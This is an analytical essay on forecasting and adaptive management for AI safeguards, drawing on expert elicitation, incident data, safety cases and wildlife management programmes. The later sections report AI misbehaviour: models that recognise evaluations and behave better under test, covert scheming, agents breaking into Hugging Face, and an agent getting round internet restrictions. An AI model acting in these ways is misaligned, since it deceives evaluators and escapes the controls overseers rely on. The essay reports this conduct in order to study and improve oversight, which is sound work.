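For the most severe harms, some critics reject expert probabilities altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify doing so to citizens who don't already share its beliefs. If it relies on a probability, it should be able to explain where the probability came from.
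2. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from someone's judgement.
3. AI has never caused human extinction, and no past events are similar enough to supply a frequency.
4. No theory allows anyone to calculate the risk either, in the way that physics and astronomy allow people to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact.
5. Judgement could still earn trust through a good record, but a record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can judge very small probabilities of unprecedented events.
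6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which the arithmetic supports. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. A century without a catastrophe would be only 2.7 times as probable under the lower estimate, so it would hardly settle which of them was right. After one year without a catastrophe, the first forecaster's Brier score would be only 0.0001 worse. The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also support the premise, since participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to study it.

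One reply is that a forecaster's record can support a judgement about an unprecedented event. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that people can reasonably give a probability for a one-off event, and that the number does not have to show how much evidence lies behind it. Elections and wars are one-off events, and some people forecast them better than others. This answers a general objection to such probabilities, but not the fifth premise, because forecasters learn within a few years whether they were right about elections and wars.

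The first premise is open to a different objection. A government that decides not to act also imposes a risk on people who may not accept its reasons. Suppose a law would halve the risk of a catastrophe and would cost a thousandth of what the catastrophe would. The law is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because

0.5 × 0.2% × 1,000 = 1

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The law is worth passing on either estimate, although they differ by a factor of about eight. If the law cost a hundredth of the loss instead, it would be worth passing only if the risk were above 2%. The specialists' estimate would then justify the law and the superforecasters' would not, and nobody could say which estimate to use.

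Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the truth may lie outside the range of the estimates, and the records on AI benchmarks show that whole panels can be wrong in the same direction. The assumption that the law halves the risk is also a judgement and is just as hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a government would still need some estimate of the risk to decide whether to adopt stronger policies with greater drawbacks.

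Their argument is weaker against forecasts of smaller harms. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event does occur, the experts put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. One event would not establish anyone's calibration, but a panel that answers many such questions could build a record within a few years. Forecasts about the safeguard in the running example are even easier to check, because every adoption produces a result after six months.

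## Monitoring: which observations should change the forecast

The result of each adoption takes six months, but a forecaster can often learn something sooner by tracking indicators, which are quantities that should change the forecast if they move after deployment. An indicator could be the number of incidents users report or the time hired testers need to get past a filter.

To use an indicator, the forecaster has to estimate how probable an observation is under each competing hypothesis, and how likely she is to notice it. Suppose she is 60% confident that a safeguard works. If it works, she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will publish a way round it within three months. If it does not work, the chance is 60%. Seeing such a publication should lower her forecast to 33%:

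P(works | published) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 33%

If nobody publishes anything, her forecast should rise to 75%.

Suppose she would notice only half of these publications. Seeing one still lowers her forecast to 33%, because halving both the 20% and the 60% leaves their ratio the same. But seeing none raises it only to 66%, since she may have missed one. If she isn't looking at all, her forecast should stay at 60%.

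### Why fewer reports can mean more incidents

Suppose a developer receives ten reports of harm in the six months before adding a safeguard and six in the six months after. That looks like a 40% improvement. But the developer has also cut its review team, which now detects 25% of incidents instead of 50%:

Before: 10 / 0.50 = 20 incidents

After: 6 / 0.25 = 24 incidents

The true number has risen by a fifth. With one fewer report, the adoption would have counted as a success in the running example, even though the true number would have stayed at 20.

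A useful safeguard can also look harmful, because many safeguards come with better monitoring. If incidents fall from 20 to 15 while detection rises from 50% to 80%, reports increase from 10 to 12.

If the detection rate stays constant, the forecaster doesn't need to know it. A drop from ten reports to six then suggests a 40% fall in incidents whether the developer detects half of them or a tenth. Otherwise, someone has to measure the detection rate, for example by reading a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the incidents in it had already been reported. If reviewers find eight incidents and two had been reported, the estimated rate is 25%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 65%. The six reports could then represent anything from 9 incidents to about 190. Even if 20 out of 80 had already been reported, the range would be 17 to 38 incidents, too wide to show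 whether incidents had risen or fallen from 20.

### Separating harm from use

Growth in use also makes incident counts harder to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts depend on the chance that someone reports an incident, the amount of use, and the harm per use. They tried to separate these factors for American conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

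Mengesha and colleagues estimated that such conversations increased from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. After roughly accounting for uncertainty in the inputs, they gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

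A news-based database would have given a very different impression. A language model's count of the cases of harm described in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that described large groups of cases, one of them OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

However, the estimated fall from 60% to 33% is not an independent observation of harm. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates. They derived those rates from OpenAI's results on challenging conversations and applied them to other companies' chatbots too. A forecaster who has already updated on OpenAI's results would count the same evidence twice by updating on this estimate too.

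### What incident records leave out

Public databases rely heavily on news stories. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says this is likely to favour incidents that are novel, emotional or deadly over technical ones, and that a report can take months to reach a database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says under-reporting probably dominates, and that companies' own figures depend partly on how much they invest in detection.

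Even a recorded incident may not show whether a safeguard failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the system involved. A forecaster may learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without learning whether the developer had switched the filter on. Developers can collect this information about their own systems, but they may keep it private.

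Companies disclose some kinds of harm much more readily than others. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings to the American securities regulator. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

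The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks into types. They used 24 types, but even when they counted a disclosure of any harm from AI as a match, 26% of incidents had no match. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and many harms to other people never cost the company anything. A harm's absence from a company's filings is therefore very weak evidence that the harm is rare.

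Legal reporting duties will fill only part of the gap. The EU requires developers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents. Neither law requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

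### Choosing indicators that would move the forecast

Nobody can watch everything, so a forecaster needs to choose indicators before deployment. One way is to calculate how far each would move the forecast on average. For a yes-or-no event and a current forecast of *q*, the average movement is

2 × q × (1 − q) × the difference between the event's probabilities under the two hypotheses

Here are three candidates for the forecaster who is 60% confident that the safeguard works:

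| Event | Chance if it works | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast if the event happens | Forecast if not | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a way round it | 20% | 60% | 33% | 75% | 19 points |
| It passes a routine test | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% | 2 points |
| Misuse causes a disaster | 0.5% | 5% | 13% | 61% | 2 points |

The routine test is a poor indicator because the safeguard will probably pass whether it works or not. A disaster would change the forecast greatly, but is unlikely during the monitoring period either way. Poor detection also reduces an indicator's value. If the forecaster notices only half of the publications, the difference in the first row falls from 40 percentage points to 20, and the average movement halves.

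### A search for questions that would settle a disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for indicators that might narrow strong disagreements about AI risk. It recruited 22 participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated the arguments, and proposed questions whose answers, due by 2030, might change their minds.

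At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their changes had not come from arguments made during the project. Lack of effort probably does not explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

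Even one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments, while its absence by 2030 would reassure the concerned group.

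Arithmetic limits how far a single question can move the sceptics, because today's forecast has to equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probability. If a sceptic at 0.12% thinks a finding has a 10% chance of happening, the finding can raise their forecast to at most 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% is 0.12%. A finding could raise it to 20% only if they gave that finding at most a 0.6% chance today. The institute similarly argues that if one question were likely to remove most of the disagreement, the groups would already disagree less.

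The most informative questions also differed between the groups. The concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects mattered little to either group. If only one side chooses the indicators, the results may therefore not change the other side's forecasts.

Part of the disagreement was about timing, which no result by 2030 could settle. Using a broader definition of harm, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the organisers chose participants for their opposing views, and found the concerned ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Experts who disagree less, or who disagree about one safeguard instead of the future of humanity,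 may reach agreement more easily. They would still need evidence that both sides consider relevant, like the sceptic and enthusiast in the earlier example.

### Asking in advance what a test result would mean

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a narrower version of this in a 2025 pilot. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

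The participants then gave forecasts for various hypothetical test results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. That would close most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would make little difference because many participants already expected it by 2027. This made RE-Bench a poor indicator, for the same reason as the routine test in the table.

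However, agreeing about the speed of progress did not lead experts and superforecasters to agree about its consequences. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every extreme event in the survey, such as global energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close this gap. METR describes the findings as only suggestive because the sample was small and participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

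Neither study asked about the effect of a safeguard, but an organiser could use the same method for one. Before deployment, the organiser would show the panel several possible readings of each indicator and ask for a revised forecast for each reading. The organiser could then drop any indicator that would hardly change anyone's forecast.

### A running estimate of misuse risk

Safeguard test results can serve as indicators if a model converts them into estimates of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this for an AI assistant that might help novices carry out a harmful project. The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long the team takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It then treats this as extra time that a real attacker would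 have to spend.

The expected annual damage in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Experts estimate all of these quantities for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results then give the chance of success with safeguards. If getting past them takes an extra time *E*,

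p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

The uplift from the protected assistant is its *R* minus the *R* for a world without it.

For example, suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Sixty percent of the people who try give up after one month, and the rest continue for three months. With invented success rates, the model gives:

| | Success after one month | Success after three months | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
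|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | $4 million | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | $26 million | $22 million |
| Safeguards add 1.5 months | 0% | 2% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Safeguards add half a month | 0% | 4% | $16 million | $12 million |

Before release, the red team needs a month and a half, so the estimated uplift is $4 million. The red team keeps testing after release, and if it later needs only half a month, the estimate rises to $12 million. The developer learns this without waiting for anyone to cause harm. The number of attempts and the damage are the hardest inputs to estimate, but as long as they stay the same, the uplift triples whatever their values are.

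This early warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because harmful projects take time. Their hypothetical developer commits to correcting the problem within one month. The method is much less suitable for harms that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests.

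The red team's time can also mislead, because it depends on the testers as well as the safeguard. If the developer hires better testers, they may get past an unchanged safeguard faster, which would raise the estimated risk. A tired or poorly paid team could make a failing safeguard look sound. The model also assumes the number of attempts is fixed, but a more helpful assistant might attract more people. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and warn that very cautious assumptions could lead to false alarms.

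### When the model changes

A new version of an AI model can make earlier observations out of date. If a developer replaces the model soon after adding a safeguard, running the same tests on both versions, with and without the safeguard, would help separate the effects of the two changes. The developer should also measure detection again, because reviewers who could recognise the old model's failures may miss new ones.

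Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested keeping a list of the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for each assumption and the modellers' confidence in it. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally preferred updating after an important change to relying on fixed dates alone. Such changes include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or evidence that an assumption is wrong. A sudden rise in the number of people attempting harm would also be a reason to update the model of misuse risk, even if the red team's results had stayed the same.

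### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less informative if a model can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, and doesn't show whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

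A rise in this ability can look like an improvement in behaviour. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Suppose a model recognises tests at those rates, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehaviour then changes as follows:

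Before: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

After: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The test shows a fall of two-thirds, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It found evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the study's models took covert actions. A drop in covert actions after such training may therefore partly reflect better recognition of the test, so it isn't a direct measure of the training's effect in real use.

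Later results are mixed. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites earlier work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. These studies covered different models and behaviours, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but they don't give forecasters a single correction for every test.

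A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so checking its replies for mentions is not enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few visible mentions in its own tests but suggests that models were probably sometimes aware without saying so. Frequent mentions are still a warning. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

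Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes bring its behaviour in tests closer to its behaviour with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which adjusting a model's internal activity removed the difference, but the researchers had trained that model to recognise tests. Outside evaluators often lack such access. A developer can instead grade a random sample of real conversations, although severe misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample.

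Without such checks, the forecaster has to give a good test result less weight. Suppose a safeguard trained into a model passes a test 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A pass would raise a 60% forecast that it works to 82%. But suppose half of the models that have a useless safeguard and would otherwise fail recognise the test and behave well. A useless safeguard then passes 65% of the time, and a pass raises the forecast only to 68%. A failure would still lower it to 30%.

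## Adaptive management: revising the intervention as results come in

Lowering the forecast for a safeguard is useful only if someone then changes the safeguard. In adaptive management, people make decisions in repeated rounds and use the results of each round to revise the competing predictions that guide the next. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it for fisheries, forests and wildlife, where managers have to act every year without knowing how nature will respond. Holling set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Walters developed its mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

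Adaptive management differs from trial and error because managers write down competing predictions before they act. Suppose a filter lets through 40 incidents in six months, and the developer decides to retrain it. One engineer thinks the filter has seen too few examples and predicts that retraining will cut incidents to 15. Another thinks attackers share workarounds faster than anyone can train against them, and predicts 35. Six months later, the count is 33, close to the second engineer's prediction.

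If incidents occur independently, a count of 33 is nearly 3,000 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. A developer who had recorded both predictions would see this and next try to slow the sharing of workarounds, whereas one working by trial and error might call the result a modest success and retrain the filter again.

Reacting to incidents can also make useless changes look effective. Someone who acts only after an especially bad month will usually see an improvement, because the next month is likely to be closer to average anyway.

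Adaptive management can be passive or active. A passive manager chooses the option that looks best given current beliefs and learns from the result. An active manager also considers what they would learn from each option, and may choose one that looks slightly worse now because its result would improve later decisions.

### One round of the mallard programme

Since 1995, the United States has used adaptive management to set its duck-hunting rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2001) describes a full round of this process for mallards in central North America.

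Biologists disagreed about two things. One was whether hunting adds to natural deaths. Under the "additive" hypothesis, every bird that hunters kill is one fewer survivor. Under the "compensatory" hypothesis, most of those birds would have died anyway, so killing up to 19% of adult males does not change how many survive.

The other disagreement was about how much crowding reduces breeding, which ecologists call density dependence. The models predict the number of young females per adult female in autumn:

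Weak density dependence: 0.825 − 0.0547 × N + 0.113 × P

Strong density dependence: 1.108 − 0.1128 × N + 0.146 × P

Here *N* is the number of mallards outside the Great Lakes states and *P* is the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies, both in millions. With 3 million ponds and 6 million mallards, the two formulas give almost the same answer, 0.84 and 0.87. With 10 million mallards, they give 0.62 and 0.42. Managers can therefore learn about crowding mainly in years when mallards are abundant.

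Combining the two disagreements gives four models, and each started with a weight of 25% in 1995. Every year, the Service chooses a hunting rule, works out each model's prediction for the following spring, surveys the birds and updates the weights.

In spring 2000, the surveys found 10.5 million mallards. The table shows roughly what the Service's equations then predict for 2001, assuming 2.5 million ponds and a season in which hunters shoot and retrieve 12% of adult males. Both assumptions are illustrative, but the weights are the Service's own:

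| Model | Weight in 2000 | Predicted mallards in 2001 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, strong density dependence | 91.2% | 8.6 million | 97.5% |
| Additive, weak density dependence | 8.8% | 9.5 million | 2.5% |
| Compensatory, strong density dependence | 0.001% | 10.1 million | 0.001% |
| Compensatory, weak density dependence | 0.001% | 11.2 million | 0.001% |

The actual estimate for 2001 was 8.7 million. To find how probable this was under each model, the Service simulated the year 10,000 times per model, with random errors in the counts of birds and ponds and in the harvest. The published weights imply that the result was 3.7 times as probable under the first model as under the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first model a weight of

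0.912 × 3.7 / (0.912 × 3.7 + 0.088) = 97.5%

The two compensatory models had done so badly in earlier years that they were already at the minimum weight, which the Service imposes so that no model drops out completely.

Finally, the Service used the new weights to calculate the best rule for every combination of mallard and pond numbers, aiming to maximise the long-term harvest while keeping the population near a goal of 8.7 million. With 6 million mallards, for instance, the table prescribes a restrictive season if there are 2.5 million ponds and a liberal one if there are 5.5 million. The 2001 surveys found 8.7 million mallards and 2.7 million ponds, so the table prescribed a liberal season.

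### What the programme learned about ducks and rules

The weight of 97.5% was far too high. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged that updating the weights shows only which model predicts best relative to the others. All four models shared a structure that overestimated the next year's population by about 25%, which favoured whichever model gave the lowest prediction. A crude correction is to divide the four predictions in the table by 1.25. This gives 6.9, 7.6, 8.1 and 9.0 million, and the model that had been closest to the true figure becomes the furthest from it.

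The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service suspected this bias and set up a committee to revise the models. For the 2007 season, the Service gave about 90% of the weight to weak density dependence, reversing its conclusion from six years earlier. A forecaster who compares rival explanations for a safeguard's failure should therefore also check whether any of them predicts the results well.

The programme has also tested forecasts of an intervention's effect. In 2002, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed hunting seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had predicted that this would raise the share of mallards that hunters take by about 15%. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), drawing on two decades of data, estimates the increase at about 4%. This estimate is uncertain, and the Service warns that a reliable one would require control groups and random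 assignment.

Managers have learned much less about restrictive seasons, because all the harvest data for these mallards from 1998 to 2023 come from liberal ones. In the Mississippi Flyway, a liberal season lasts 60 days with a limit of six ducks a day, and a restrictive one lasts 30 days with a limit of three. The Service expects hunters to take 11.1% of adult males in a liberal season and 5.5% in a restrictive one, but the second figure still depends on prior beliefs about how the rules compare.

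Under passive management, the liberal rule looked best each year, so nobody found out how many birds a stricter rule would save. A developer who always applies the same safeguard to every user has the same problem.

The programme now estimates the effects of hunting and crowding directly, instead of weighing four fixed models against one another. It also chooses each season's rule before the spring survey. The count of 6.61 million mallards in 2024 led to a liberal season for 2025. Because of the pandemic, the Service had no usable population counts for 2020 and 2021, so it used the model's predictions instead and could not test them in those years.

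The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) supplies the counts for the 2027–28 season. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts liberal rules again nationwide, although mallard numbers have fallen. Its panellists blame the decline on drought and habitat loss rather than hunting.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing new evidence instead of before. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and averts harm worth 30 if it works, but has only a 30% chance of working. Without further evidence, a developer should decline it, because its expected net benefit is

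0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1

If the developer could find out for certain before choosing, it would adopt the safeguard only when it works. The expected gain is then

0.3 × (30 − 10) = 6

Perfect evidence is therefore worth 6. Suppose instead that a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the safeguard works. Of 100 such safeguards, 30 work, and 24 of those pass the trial. So do 14 of the 70 that don't work. Adopting all 38 costs 380 and averts harm worth 720, a gain of 340. The trial is therefore worth 3.4 per safeguard, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that.

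Evidence that cannot change the decision has no value in this sense. If the safeguard had a 90% chance of working, it would still have a 69% chance after failing the trial. The developer needs only a one-in-three chance to break even, so it would adopt the safeguard whatever the trial found.

Delay lowers the trial's value. If the safeguard would avert its harm evenly over five years and the trial takes one of them, only 24 of the 30 is left to avert, and the trial is worth about 2. But if ten developers face the same choice and the result applies to all of them, the trial is worth 34 to the group, although none of them would pay more than 3.4 for it alone. A regulator or funder may therefore have to pay for trials that no single company would run.

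Passive and active managers would decide differently given the same numbers. Suppose the developer can try the safeguard on a tenth of its users, at a tenth of the cost and benefit. This pilot has an expected net benefit of −0.1, so a passive manager would decline it and learn nothing. But if the pilot's result is as reliable as the trial's, that result is worth about 3.1 for the decision about the remaining users, so an active manager would accept the small expected loss.

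The break-even point can also serve as a stopping rule. If each adoption in the running example costs 10 and averts 30 when it succeeds, developers should stop once the forecast falls below one-third. Starting from Beta(6,4), the forecast would fall below that level after nine failures in a row. With the same mean but a prior weight of three cases, it would do so after only three failures. An overconfident panel can therefore keep a useless safeguard in place for years, even if everyone follows the rule.

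### The whooping cranes

Conservationists began reintroducing whooping cranes, an endangered species, to eastern North America in 2001. The released birds survived well enough but raised few young. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, note that several dozen hypotheses could explain the failure, many of which call for very different responses.

The researchers had too little data to choose between the hypotheses, so they asked an expert panel. The experts described the hypotheses and gave each a prior weight. They also proposed management strategies and predicted how the population would respond to each strategy under each hypothesis. These weights and predictions are enough to calculate which strategy has the best expected outcome and how much the managers would gain by learning the true cause.

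According to *Eliciting and valuing information* (2012), a blog post about the study, Runge and colleagues calculated the value of resolving each of eight hypotheses separately. They found that the strategy with the best expected outcome differed from the one the managers would learn most from.

An invented example with two possible causes, each with a probability of 50%, shows how this can happen. The figures are the number of chicks that survive each season:

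| Strategy | If A is the cause | If B is the cause | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Treat B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Treat both lightly | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Treating both causes lightly gives the best result for one season, but the managers could hardly tell from six or seven chicks which cause was responsible. Treating A would produce either ten chicks or two, which would probably settle the question.

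Over two seasons, treating both lightly gives 13 chicks on average. Treating A in the first season gives 6, but the managers learn the cause and can use the right treatment in the second season, which gives 9 on average, for a total of 15. Giving up half a chick in the first season to learn the cause is therefore better, unless there will be no second season.

A panel on AI safeguards could answer the same questions. For example, it could list the reasons a filter might fail, weight them, and predict how well each repair would work under each explanation. But if the panel leaves out the true cause, it may use the results to recommend research into the wrong ones. Learning can also be slow even with expert priors. In 2015, after years of adjusting how the cranes were managed, researchers were still substantially uncertain about why breeding failed, and they turned to expert judgement again.

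### Why few programmes complete the loop

Adaptive management has a poor record. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters counted about 100 attempts and judged most to be failures because the managers never carried out an experiment. Several of the few attempts that did include an experiment had serious problems with monitoring.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched 1,336 articles and found only 61 that claimed to practise adaptive management. Those articles described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Some managers may have adapted successfully without publishing, so the true share could be higher than 13 in 54, but unpublished results cannot help other managers forecast.

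Walters gave three main reasons for the failures. Agencies lacked the money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody with enough commitment took charge of the work.

The first problem should be smaller for AI companies, which can count many kinds of event in their own logs instead of surveying by aircraft. The second may be worse, because if a company writes down a 40% chance that its safeguard will fail, critics and competitors can quote the estimate, and someone who later sues the company might use it as evidence.

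The mallard programme had unusual advantages. The government has to set hunting rules every year, the surveys already existed, and the agencies do not compete for customers. Even so, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) lists a session on "an emerging crisis" for the programme and another on the factors limiting it.

### Commitments and pauses by AI developers

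Adaptive management would require an AI developer to write down, before acting, a prediction of what the intervention will do, an indicator to test that prediction, and a rule for what to change in response to the result. Most current practice lacks at least one of these.

In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to apply a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, it might commit to adding stronger filters before releasing any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. This sets an indicator and a decision rule in advance but includes no forecast of how much the filters will reduce the risk, so a developer that keeps the commitment will learn whether its model crossed the threshold but may not learn whether the filters worked.

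The developer could easily add the missing prediction. It could forecast that the filters will reduce the share of hired testers' attacks that succeed from 40% to 5%, and promise to restrict access if the share is still above 15% after three months.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, raises a different objection to if-then commitments. A capability that developers can measure may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in one that nobody measured.

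Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which serve as indicators. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, added Risk Reports. A risk assessment alone is not a prediction that results can test, but Anthropic could add one to each report by stating what it expects to observe, such as the number of successful jailbreaks. It could then use the next report to compare the prediction with what happened.

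Anthropic has loosened the policy's decision rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have good reasons, since a pause by one company could let a less careful one move ahead. But an outsider now also has to know how far ahead Anthropic is to predict what it will do after a bad result.

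In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

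These pauses may well have prevented harm, but on the public record they look reactive. The indicator was an incident that had already happened, and the condition for resuming was the company's own confidence. Nobody published a prediction of how often agents would escape once the new safeguards were in place, so the September incident could not clearly support or contradict one.

A restart could instead depend on a test result. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI predicts one attempted escape per 1,000 test runs if its new safeguards work and ten if they do not, and it will resume training only if 1,000 runs produce three attempts or fewer. If attempts occur independently, working safeguards would pass this test 98% of the time and failing ones 1% of the time. The test would be much less informative if the agents could recognise it.

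OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. This requirement could serve as a rule for restarting training if it specified in advance who judges the safety case and what evidence would defeat it. To be part of an adaptive management loop, the safety case would have to include predictions that the next stage of training could contradict. The hypothetical misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes closer, because it ties its running estimate of risk to a deadline for correcting problems.

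Regulators, rather than developers, could run the loop. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. Developers would update the models with test results and incidents. In principle, this arrangement includes all three parts of the loop, but they leave it to policymakers to set the limits.

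### Regulation triggered by forecasts

Abaluck proposes using forecasts of disaster to trigger pauses in AI development. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability exceeded a set threshold, the company would have to pause further development and could face an audit by humans. It could resume once the predicted risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

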